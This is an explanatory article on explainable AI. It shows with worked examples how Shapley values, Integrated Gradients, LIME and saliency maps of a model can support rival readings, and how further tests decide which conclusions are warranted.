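# How the same explanation of a machine learning model can support opposite conclusions, and how to tell which are warranted

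## What an explanation method returns and where interpretation begins

An explanation method is a procedure that takes a trained model and reports which parts of an input, or which training examples, mattered to one of its outputs. Developers use these methods to find faults, doctors and loan officers to decide whether to rely on a prediction, and auditors to establish who is responsible for it. The field is called explainable AI, or XAI. Its methods return numbers, heatmaps and lists of examples. People then have to interpret what these show about the model, and two competent people can draw opposite conclusions from the same chart.

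### A prediction and two ways of explaining it

A model is a mathematical function that takes an input's features (the entries on a loan form, the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review) and returns a prediction, such as a label or a risk score. During training, an algorithm adjusts the function's parameters until its predictions fit a large set of examples whose answers the developers already have.

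An imaginary bank uses a model to predict how likely an applicant is to default. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, the model has only two features: whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year, and whether her debts exceed half her income. An applicant with neither problem gets a predicted risk of 0.10. One applicant has both problems and gets 0.50. The bank lends only below 0.25, so it turns her down.

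Feature attribution divides a prediction among the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the result as a vector that distributes credit or blame. For the rejected applicant, a method might return 0.20 for the missed payment and 0.20 for the debts. These scores add up to 0.40, the gap between her prediction of 0.50 and the prediction of 0.10 for an applicant with neither problem. That second applicant is the baseline against which the method measures each contribution. For a photograph, the method returns a score for every pixel, and software draws the scores as a heatmap, or saliency map.

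Example-based methods return records from the training data. One such method might return three past borrowers whose records match the applicant's, all of whom defaulted. Another might return the record that most influenced the prediction. If the bank had trained the model without that borrower, the applicant's predicted risk would have been 0.46. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) describes an AI explanation as information about what influences a model's decision, whether in the input or in the training data, so its description covers example-based methods too.

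### Output, reading and conclusion

Everything in the bank example so far is explanation output, meaning what a method returns before anyone interprets it. A reading is what someone takes the output to show about how the model works. A conclusion is the claim about the model that the person then asserts or acts on. In ordinary speech, people combine the three. For example, "The heatmap shows that it recognised the beak" refers to an output, interprets it, and asserts a claim about the model.

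*XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) defines interpretation as "the assignment of meaning (to an explanation)". In its example, a classifier labels a picture "chicken", and the pixels on the bird's beak get high attribution scores. A formula applied to the model produces these scores. A person assigns meaning to them by concluding that the model detected a beak and that it associates beaks with chickens.

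*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) separates explanations from their interpretation more sharply. It treats an explanation as a statistic that summarises a complicated function in a short list of numbers, much as a mean summarises a data set. The inventors of a method must separately show that its statistic answers a question people actually have, and the paper argues that nobody has done this for feature attribution. Feature attribution methods are all said to measure which features are important, but they often give very different scores for the same prediction, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

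Palacio and colleagues take a less strict view, treating the meaning of an output as a kind of contract between whoever produces it and whoever reads it. The stricter view seems safer for anyone with a decision to make, because people can agree that red means a high score, but their agreement can't determine how the model will treat the next applicant.

Two readers can draw opposite conclusions from the two scores of 0.20. One takes them to mean that each problem adds 0.20 to the risk by itself. An applicant with a missed payment and modest debts would then have a predicted risk of 0.30, and the bank would refuse her. This reader concludes that the bank, using this model, refuses people over a single missed payment. The other reader thinks the model raises the risk only when both problems occur together. The same applicant would then stay at 0.10 and get her loan, so this reader concludes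 that a single missed payment is not enough for a refusal.

| Applicant | Risk if each problem counts separately | Risk if only the combination counts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Missed payment only | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| High debts only | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Both problems | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Attribution scores for the applicant with both | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.20 |

The bottom row is correct if the method computes Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order of adding the features. In the model where only the combination raises risk, the first problem added contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.40, so each averages 0.20. Any other model with a risk of 0.10 for applicants with neither problem and 0.50 for those with both also gives each problem a score of 0.20, provided it assigns the same risk to the two applicants with a single problem.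 Rival readings are accounts of a model that fit the same explanation output but predict different behaviour on some other input.

### Why a faithful output can still mislead

Philosophers of science call it underdetermination when the available evidence fits more than one hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a shopper who spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits, for example, both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. Some underdetermination lasts only until more evidence comes in, while some might remain even with all possible evidence. The bank's case is of the first kind, because a single query to the model, with the missed payment and without the debts, would settle it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi,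 Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. It uses the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available interactions cannot distinguish. An attribution for one applicant narrows the hypotheses to such a class, and it supports the first one a reader thinks of no more than the others.

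The readers disagree even though the bank's scores are already the exact Shapley values of its model, so a more faithful method is unlikely to settle the disagreement. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation output correctly describes the model it is about, and an unfaithful output is a poor starting point for interpretation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers should grade faithfulness by degree, because a yes-or-no standard may be one that no method can realistically meet.

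Researchers also disagree about what faithfulness means. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) count gradient-based methods, which measure how sharply the output moves when a feature changes slightly, as faithful by design because they compute the formula that defines them. In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) say saliency maps are not faithful because they only approximate the model's processing. Both positions are defensible, since a gradient map can show exactly how sensitive the output is to each pixel but explain poorly how the network arrived at its answer. Anyone who calls an explanation faithful should therefore say what it is faithful to.

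People have long drawn wrong conclusions from correct statistics. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, but people often mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Bordt and colleagues list similar mistakes with explanations: people take a score of zero as proof that the feature is irrelevant to the prediction, a zero for a protected attribute as proof that the model is fair, and attributions as evidence of causes in the real world. In the bank's case, the last mistake would be to conclude that missing a payment makes people default. The scores describe the model's arithmetic, and Sarpong and Commey note that most attributions have a causal meaning only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that authors rarely state those assumptions.

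This is a different mistake from choosing the wrong rival. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotion in a dead fish, distinguishes the two. It uses "non-identifiability" for cases where several incompatible explanations fit a system equally well, and "mismatch" for cases where someone measured a different quantity from the one the claim is about. Further queries to the model can resolve the bank readers' disagreement, but they can't reveal why borrowers default.

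### One word for several things

Some disagreements over explanations arise because people mean different things by the word. Gilpin and colleagues call "explanation" a suitcase word, Marvin Minsky's term for a word that people pack with several meanings. They imagine a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the software interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know the purpose of the manoeuvre, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage. An answer to any one of these questions is an explanation, but it may be useless to those asking the other two.

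*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes explaining why a behaviour came about from justifying it as correct. Attribution scores can at best explain. A loan officer who cites "0.20 for the missed payment" as the reason an applicant *deserved* refusal has gone from explaining the decision to justifying it, without any new evidence.

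According to the same paper, an explanation succeeds if further observations don't contradict the reader's resulting picture of the model. On this view, faithfulness is useful but not strictly necessary. The paper also warns that when an explanation omits part of the causal story, readers are liable to fill the gap themselves and get it wrong. Both of the bank's readers pass the paper's coherence test until somebody runs the query that distinguishes between their interpretations, which is a good reason to run it early.

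### Three sources of disagreement

People who disagree about an explanation may be looking at different explanations. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* observes that a model's decision on one input almost always has more than one possible explanation. SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the behaviour around one input, rest on different assumptions and can give different explanations even when both are working correctly.

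They may also be looking at different models. The bank could train two models that predict defaults equally well but weigh the features differently. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) concludes that if the data do not single out one model, they do not determine a single set of feature attributions.

Or they may have the same model, method and chart but read the chart differently, which is how one explanation comes to support opposite conclusions. The variety of methods and models makes the problem worse because it increases the number of things a single chart might mean. A reader who has seen only the scores 0.20 and 0.20 does not know whether another method or a second training run would have produced different scores. The possible explanations for the pattern therefore include the method's settings and the particular training run, as well as what the model does with missed payments.

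Bove and colleagues' typology of explanation failures helps classify the three sources. It separates failures of the system (the model together with the explanation method) from those that arise when users interpret a system with no technical fault.

| Failure | What happens | Source of disagreement it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| System: misleading | The prediction is wrong, or the explanation is unfaithful | None of the three directly; the output is unsound |
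| System: competing | Parts of a single explanation conflict | Several readings of one explanation |
| System: unstable | One method gives inconsistent outputs for similar or identical inputs | Several explanations of one prediction, where the inputs are identical |
| System: incompatible | Different methods, or different settings of one method, conflict | Several explanations of one prediction |
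| User: mismatched | The format does not meet the user's need | Several readings of one explanation |
| User: counterintuitive | The content contradicts what an expert already knows | Several readings of one explanation |
| User: biased inference | A cognitive bias distorts the interpretation | Several readings of one explanation |

Gilpin and colleagues discuss a case that shows how people can disagree about a counterintuitive explanation. A saliency map for a cancer classifier highlights the name of the hospital on the scan. The map accurately reflects a faulty model, but a radiologist who expected to see a tumour marked could just as easily conclude that the map is faulty.

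The typology fits less well in two places. First, it has no class for equally accurate models, since it assumes a single given model; it only mentions in passing, under unstable explanations, that several equally good solutions can coexist. Second, it attributes users' misreadings to expectations, prior knowledge or bias, and the bank's two readers need not have any of these. The closest class for them is competing explanations, where Bove and colleagues point out that attributions often leave out interactions between features. Their scheme classifies failures mostly by the component at fault or by a clash between components, but the bank's model, attribution method and two readers can each be working properly, and the fault, if there is one, is in relying on the scores alone.

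### The order of the work

Someone drawing or judging a conclusion from an explanation can follow five steps in order: compute, list, check, test, report. Computing means working out what the numbers measure under the method's own definition. For the rejected applicant, each problem gets 0.20, measured relative to an applicant with neither. Listing means setting out the readings that fit those numbers, including the uninteresting ones. Checking means finding out whether the pattern is an artefact, by seeing if it survives another method or a retrained model. This comes before testing because there is little point in choosing between two readings of a pattern that arose by accident.

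The next step is to test the model on an input for which the remaining readings imply different outputs. For the bank, that is an applicant with a missed payment and modest debts. If the model returns 0.10, the report can state that in this model, compared with an applicant who has neither problem, a missed payment raises the predicted risk only in combination with high debts. The second reader believed this from the start, but it became a warranted conclusion only after the test. A warranted conclusion is a claim that the output supports together with stated assumptions and tests that rival readings failed.

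## Working out what attribution scores state

Working out what an attribution score means takes little more than arithmetic, but it requires knowing which baseline the method compared the input with and what the method substituted for the features it treated as absent. People looking at a chart often lack this information.

### The Shapley formula and the baseline

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to share a team's winnings among its players. In machine learning, the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. The formula needs a value function, v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. For a model with d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

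φᵢ = (1/d!) × Σ_R [ v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R) ]

The sum runs over all d! orders in which the features can join. S_R is the set of features that come before feature i in the order R, so the bracket holds the change in output when feature i joins them. Two features can join in only two orders, and the formula becomes

φ₁ = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({2}) ]

Whatever order the features are added in, the changes in the output add up to the difference between the output with all the features and the output with none. The scores therefore add up to the same difference, a property researchers call completeness.

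A trained model can't run on an incomplete application, so the value function has to fill in the missing fields. The simplest choice is to copy them from one baseline record, which in the bank example was an applicant with neither problem. Suppose an analyst instead compares the rejected applicant with someone who missed a payment but has modest debts. The missed payment now scores 0 because both applicants have one. The debts score 0.20 if the bank's model counts each problem separately and 0.40 if it counts only the combination.

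This baseline distinguishes the two possible models, but it also produces a zero that someone could misread as meaning the missed payment did the applicant no harm. Clearing the missed payment would cut her predicted risk from 0.50 to either 0.30 or 0.10, depending on the model.

When an image method uses an all-black baseline, black pixels also score zero, however they affect the network's output. Sarpong and Commey list other common baselines, including the average record, a blurred copy of the image and a sample of the training data. With a sample, the method averages over the sampled records, and the scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

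The table sets Shapley values beside three other common scores.

| Score | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Average the change in output when the feature joins, over all orders | How much does this feature add, relative to the baseline, averaged over which others are already present? |
| Gradient | Take the slope of the output with respect to the feature, at the input | How fast does the output change if this feature moves by a tiny amount? |
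| Integrated Gradients | Average that slope along the straight line from baseline to input, then multiply by the distance the feature moves | How much of the change from baseline to input builds up through this feature along that line? |
| LIME | Fit a linear function to the model's outputs on varied copies of the input | Which linear rule best imitates the model around this input? |

Shapley values are complete, and so are Integrated Gradients scores if the model is smooth enough. Gradients and LIME coefficients don't necessarily add up to any particular quantity.

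### Three models with the same scores

The table compares three model functions of two features, using a baseline of (0,0) and an input of (1,1). All three return 2 for this input.

| Model | Output at (0,0) | Output at (1,0) | Output at (0,1) | Output at (1,1) | Shapley values | Drop when feature 1 returns to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 2·x₁·x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 |
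| 2·max(x₁, x₂) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) | 0 |

In the sum, each feature contributes 1 whether it is added first or second. In the product, as in the bank model in which only the combination counts, the whole 2 is credited to the feature added second, while in the maximum it is credited to the feature added first. Averaged over the two orders, each feature's contribution is 1 in all three cases.

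Someone who sees the scores (1, 1) could conclude either that feature 1 is necessary or that it is dispensable. The first conclusion is correct for the product, since the output falls to 0 without feature 1, and the second is correct for the maximum. If the features were problems on a loan application and a high output meant refusal, the two conclusions would lead to opposite advice. An applicant with both problems would need to fix only one under the product, but both under the maximum.

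Adding and subtracting the two Shapley formulas shows where the information went:

φ₁ + φ₂ = f(1,1) − f(0,0)

φ₁ − φ₂ = f(1,0) − f(0,1)

The scores determine the total change and the difference between the two single-feature outputs, but not the level of those outputs. If f(1,0) and f(0,1) both equal t, the scores are (1, 1) for every t, but removing feature 1 lowers the output by 2 − t.

The shortfall grows quickly with more features. For d features, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) counts d equations, one for each score, and 2ᵈ − 1 unknown values of v. Two features give two equations for three unknowns, and ten features give ten equations for 1,023.

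Switching to Integrated Gradients doesn't help, because it also gives (1, 1) for both the sum and the product. It is undefined for the maximum, because the two features are equal all along the straight line from (0,0) to (1,1), and the function has no gradient where they are equal. The plain gradient at (1,1) does separate the sum from the product, with slopes of 1 for the sum and 2 for the product, but it is also undefined for the maximum.

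### When one feature copies another

When the baseline is a sample of data, the value function can fill in absent features in two ways. The interventional version draws them from the data without regard to the features already present:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The conditional version, which some papers call observational, uses only records that match the features already present:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

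If all we know about an applicant is that she is 19, the interventional version may give her thirty years of employment. The conditional version won't, but it requires estimating what employment histories 19-year-olds have, and doing the same for every other combination of features. This is hard when there are many features, which is one reason most software uses interventional values.

When the features are independent of each other, the two versions agree. They differ most when one feature duplicates another. Suppose a model returns x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Half the records are (0,0) and half are (1,1). The table shows how to calculate the scores at (1,1).

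| Features present | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values for (x₁, x₂) | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The two versions differ only in the row for x₂. Under the interventional version, x₁ can still be 0 or 1 when x₂ is fixed at 1, so the average output stays at 0.5 and x₂ gets an attribution of 0. Under the conditional version, every record with x₂ = 1 also has x₁ = 1, so the output rises to 1. Whichever feature is added first is then credited with the full increase of 0.5, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25.

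A model that returns x₂ and a model that returns the average of x₁ and x₂ both give the same output as the original model on every record in the data. All three models have conditional values of (0.25, 0.25), because conditional values depend only on outputs for inputs that occur in the data. The interventional values are (0.5, 0) for the model that returns x₁, (0, 0.5) for the one that returns x₂, and (0.25, 0.25) for the one that returns the average.

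So the scores (0.25, 0.25) can support "the model uses both features" if they are interventional but not if they are conditional. A chart labelled only "SHAP values" doesn't show which kind they are.

### When a score shows that the model uses a feature

Here, a model uses a feature if there are two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different outputs. An interventional Shapley value is an average of output differences between pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature being scored. If the model ignores the feature, every difference is zero and so is the score. A non-zero score therefore shows that the model uses the feature, provided the value is exact. SHAP software usually estimates it from samples, and the estimate can vary between runs. The same argument works for Shapley values with a single baseline record, for gradients and for Integrated Gradients. It fails for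 conditional Shapley values, which can be non-zero for a feature the model ignores, as with the ignored copy that scored 0.25.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same thing in health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but left out body mass index. Its interventional value was zero. Its conditional value was not, because body mass index correlates with features the model does use, and those features received less credit as a result. An auditor who read the conditional values as a record of the model's inputs would wrongly report that the model uses body mass index.

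Even interventional values warrant only the claim that the output depends on the feature *somewhere* among the inputs that the method put together, some of which may never occur. In the example with the copied feature, the total of 0.5 depends on the model's outputs for real records, but the split between x₁ and x₂ depends entirely on the model's outputs at (1,0) and (0,1), which never appear in the data.

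A score of zero is weaker evidence than a non-zero score. Suppose a model returns 1 if exactly one of its two features is 1, and otherwise returns 0. With a baseline of (0,0), feature 1 adds 1 to the output if it joins first and subtracts 1 if it joins second, so at (1,1) the two cancel and it scores 0. Feature 2 also scores 0, yet changing either feature would flip the output.

Such cancellations can persist however many inputs someone checks. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show this in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. They built a function on data arranged in a ring, where the output clearly varies with feature 1 but the interventional score of feature 1 is zero at every point of the ring. They chose the function's values off the ring, where there are no data but the interventional method still evaluates the function, so that everything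 cancels.

They also prove that if a feature's score is zero on every combination of the features' individual values, including combinations absent from the data, then the model's output over those combinations does not depend on that feature. The converse also holds. In practice, an analyst can shuffle each column of the data table independently, compute SHAP values for the shuffled records, and average their absolute values for each feature. A small average justifies dropping the feature. Scientists commonly average over the original records instead, which does not give this guarantee.

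### True to the model or true to the data

When Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, they defined it with conditional values but used interventional ones as an approximation. Researchers have argued about the choice ever since. Some object that conditional values credit features the model ignores, and others that interventional values depend on impossible inputs, such as the 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. The conflict has led some to distrust Shapley values altogether.

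Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on what the person wants to know. They call interventional values "true to the model", because these give credit only to features the model uses, and conditional values "true to the data", because these spread credit over features that carry the same information. They support each claim with an experiment.

The loan experiment used records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and a logistic regression that predicted default. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by their scores, then set up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted log odds of default fell far more with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one.

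This result follows from how interventional values are defined, as Chen and colleagues themselves explain. In a linear model, a feature's interventional value is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is exactly how much the output falls when someone sets the feature to its mean. The test therefore measured the quantity that the interventional ranking sorts by. The result still confirms that an applicant who wants to know what would change *this model's* prediction should ask for interventional values.

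For the other half, they used gene expression data from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a Lasso, a sparse linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would want the correlated ones on the list, including those the Lasso dropped.

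Conditional values give credit both to a gene that drives the response and to one that merely varies with it, so they don't measure cause. They are useful for finding candidate genes but not for choosing among them. Chen and colleagues got similar results without conditional values by training an Elastic Net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated genes, and explaining it with interventional values. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

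*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an ongoing debate over when to use each version of the Shapley value, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting the value so that one explanation covers both the model and the dependence between features.

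Chen and colleagues' distinction is most of what a reader needs to judge a conclusion. The claim "the model relies on x₂" needs interventional values, while "x₂ carries information about the prediction" can rest on conditional ones. Errors arise when someone computes one kind of value and makes the claim that goes with the other.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The sum, the product and the maximum might look like a trick, three functions picked because their scores coincide. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such coincidences are available for practically any question about how a model behaves near an input. Their main theorem needs several conditions:

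- The attribution method is complete, so its scores add up to the prediction minus the average output over the baseline.
- The method is also linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.
- The model could be any member of a rich class, one that includes functions with whatever behaviour is in question near the input and straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.
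- The feature can take a range of values around the input, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood in question. A single training record outside it is enough.

Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP are complete and linear. The theorem does not cover conditional SHAP, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for it. The theorem also does not apply to yes-or-no features like the bank's, which have no nearby values.

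A model with one feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Completeness then fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), whatever else the method does. A steady model returns x. A peaked model rises from 0 to 1.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.75, then falls in a straight line, passing through 1 at x = 1 and continuing down. Both models give the feature a score of 1, but a small increase in the feature from x = 1 raises the steady model's output and lowers the peaked model's.

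The general proof extends this construction to any behaviour near the input and any score. The builder leaves the function unchanged within the neighbourhood and tilts a straight piece outside it until the average output over the baseline produces the chosen score. Linearity lets the builder do this for one feature at a time. Two models can therefore have the same score when they behave in opposite ways near the input, and different scores when they behave identically there.

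Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence as a limit on hypothesis tests. A user looks only at the attribution and decides between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each measured on the model for which the user's rule does worst. The theorem gives

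specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the attribution and rejects the first hypothesis with probability τ has a sensitivity of τ and a specificity of 1 − τ, which already reaches this limit. In this sense, the scores are no better than random guessing. The result concerns guarantees over every model in the class, so it doesn't mean that people who read SHAP charts are right half the time about the models they train.

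The theorem applies to several tasks for which people use attributions, including recourse, which involves deciding whether to raise or lower a feature to improve an outcome, and checking whether a model reacts to a feature that should be irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray. A positive score does not in general mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero does not mean that the output is insensitive to it. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example in which a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

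Since real training might favour well-behaved models, they also looked at average performance. For a simple family of curves with randomly drawn coefficients, the sign of the score did not match the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, all standard, and tested whether the scores could predict what happened when one feature moved by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

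These experiments are good evidence against using SHAP to predict the effect of small changes, but poor evidence that SHAP miscalculates its scores. They tested a narrow range around the input, while SHAP compares the input with records from the whole training set, so a weak result would be expected even if the scores were calculated correctly.

### What the theorems leave possible

The theorem is about what users can infer from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, but later papers have described it more broadly. Sarpong and Commey present it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), which studies how rankings of correlated features flip when a model is retrained, describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. But SHAP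 and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Several kinds of inference are still warranted. If the model is known to be linear, dividing a feature's score by the feature's distance from the baseline recovers the coefficient exactly. The gradient is reliable for questions about sufficiently small changes, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove alongside their negative results. A non-zero interventional score also shows that the model makes some use of the feature, since this conclusion doesn't require knowing where the dependence lies.

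Günther and colleagues have since asked how simple a model has to be for an explanation to narrow down which model it is. They compare the set of all models that fit a prediction with the smaller set that also fits its explanation. They call an explanation informative if the smaller set is measurably less flexible, meaning that its members are worse at fitting random labels. SHAP explanations are informative for decision trees with a fixed maximum depth, but not for trees of unlimited depth.

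The reason is that an input's SHAP scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep tree can isolate any finite set of other points in tiny regions and assign any outputs there without changing the scores. A shallow tree has too few regions to do this.

Duplicated features make the problem worse. In an example from Günther and colleagues, the data lie on the line x₁ = x₂, and interventional SHAP is uninformative even for functions on a simple grid, because a function's values off the line can offset any change to its values on the line. However, an explanation is informative under their definition if it reduces flexibility at all, so a great many models may be consistent with an informative explanation.

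They suggest that developers disclose more than a score, for example that the model is simple in a specified way or that its explanations are stable across a region around the input. For gradients, they prove that a guarantee of stability can make an uninformative explanation informative, but an applicant who has only a chart has no such guarantee.

Anyone who can run the model has a more direct option, which is to evaluate it repeatedly near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a crude version. To find out whether a feature matters within a distance δ of the input, draw n random values in that range, run the model on each, and see whether the output moves. The calculation assumes that the output cannot change faster than some known rate L. If the feature has no effect there, the test never raises a false alarm. If it can move the output by at least ε, the probability of detecting this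 is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five evaluations give a probability of about 92% for a single feature. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together. For a watermark covering ten pixels, with the same tolerances, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that exceeding 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. A developer with a fast model can run that many, but an outside auditor who pays for each query may not be able to afford them.

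The repeated test is also informative only about the question it was designed for. Before running it, someone has to decide which feature to vary, how far to vary it, and what change in the output would count as evidence. Those decisions depend on which interpretations of the scores are still possible.

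## Listing what a highlighted word or image region leaves open

The features in the bank's loan model had plain names, so the only doubt was how the model combined them. Highlighted words and image regions raise a further doubt, because each has many properties and the highlight does not show which of them the model encoded. A useful list of rival readings therefore states, for each reading, which property the model would have encoded and what change to the input would alter the output.

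### The parts of a complete account

Jacovi and colleagues offer a template for such a list, which they take from research on how people explain each other's behaviour. They illustrate it with a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on the camera led the software to misread a 20 km/h sign as a 50 km/h sign, so the car was travelling at 50 when a bump threw it off the road. A complete account names three things:

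- the cause in the input, which is the sign as the dirty camera recorded it
- the internal representation, which is a speed limit of 50
- the contrast case, which is a clean camera, with which the car would have driven at 20.

The bump is an external cause because it contributed to the crash without affecting what the software encoded. Applying the template to explanation methods leaves out external causes, because those methods cover only the AI component.

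Readers often fill the gaps in an explanation by imagining what they would have noticed in the model's place. Expertise doesn't prevent this. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study in which computer science students attributed human-like thinking to AI systems after reading explanations, as did people with no training in AI.

The table applies the template to feature attribution.

| Part of the account | Does the attribution supply it? | What a reader may add |
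|---|---|---|
| Cause in the input | Yes: the highlighted words or pixels | Nothing |
| Internal representation | No | Whatever the word or region means to the reader |
| Contrast case | Yes for images and sound, no for text | The first alternative that comes to mind |

Images and text differ in the last row. Making a pixel slightly brighter gives a definite alternative, but a language model converts each word into a list of numbers, and a small change to those numbers usually matches no word. Even with images, the alternative used by the method is rarely the one the reader has in mind. A gradient compares a pixel with a slightly brighter one, while the reader may be imagining the dog without its ears. Jacovi and colleagues also apply the template to training examples, which leave different parts of it blank.

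### "Best Mexican I've ever had!"

In their text example, an imaginary classifier labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It labels "Best Mexican I've ever had!" positive, and the explanation highlights "Mexican". One reader assumes the word matters because it names a national cuisine, and contrasts the review with "Best Indian I've ever had!" Another assumes it matters because it names a kind of food, and contrasts the review with "Best fish I've ever had!"

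Another possibility is that the classifier responds to the word itself, perhaps because one popular restaurant's reviews filled the training data. The table shows whether each reading predicts a change in the classifier's score. The last two sentences extend the original example.

| Altered sentence | National cuisine matters | Kind of food matters | The word itself matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Indian I've ever had! | Change | No change | Change |
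| Best fish I've ever had! | Change | Change | Change |
| Best Mexican beer I've ever had! | No change | Change | No change |
| Best Oaxacan I've ever had! | No change | No change | Change |

The fish sentence can't help us choose between these readings because all three predict a change. The Indian and Oaxacan sentences together can, because each reading predicts a different pattern of changes across the two. If neither sentence changes the score, the food reading is still possible, but it is also possible that the attribution was wrong and the word never mattered. The beer sentence can distinguish between these two possibilities.

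Some predictions are less certain than the table suggests. Oaxaca is a Mexican state, but a classifier that has rarely seen "Oaxacan" might react to the word's unfamiliarity, regardless of what it has learned about cuisine. It could also respond to more than one property at once. Testers should therefore decide beforehand how large a change in the score counts as an effect.

### A pronoun that may or may not signal gender

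Jacovi and colleagues' other text example is a highlighted pronoun. Suppose a hiring model scores Dr Lee on the sentence "Dr Lee took over the clinic, and she doubled its income", and the explanation highlights "she". One auditor concludes that the model uses Dr Lee's gender, and might accuse the company of discrimination. Another concludes that the model uses the pronoun only to work out who doubled the income.

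If "he" replaces "she" in the sentence, the first auditor expects a different score and the second expects the same one. They also disagree about "Dr Lee left the clinic to Ms Park, and she doubled its income", where "she" refers to someone else. The first auditor expects "she" to affect Dr Lee's score as before, while the second expects Dr Lee to lose the credit. Jacovi and colleagues predict that a reader who wrongly assumes the gender reading will run into a contradiction on sentences like this one. Swapping in "he" is the cleaner test, though, because it changes only the pronoun.

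### Where the evidence is and what it is

A saliency map has the same gap, and the formula for Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods for images, shows how it arises. Developers designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, which turn a photograph into a stack of grids. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, give the calculation in two steps:

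αₖ = average over all positions of ∂y/∂Aₖ(u,v)

L(u,v) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u,v) )

Here y is the score for a class, Aₖ(u,v) is the strength of pattern k at position (u,v), and αₖ measures how sensitive the score is to that pattern. ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. Because L sums over all the patterns, it shows which positions contributed to the map but not which patterns did.

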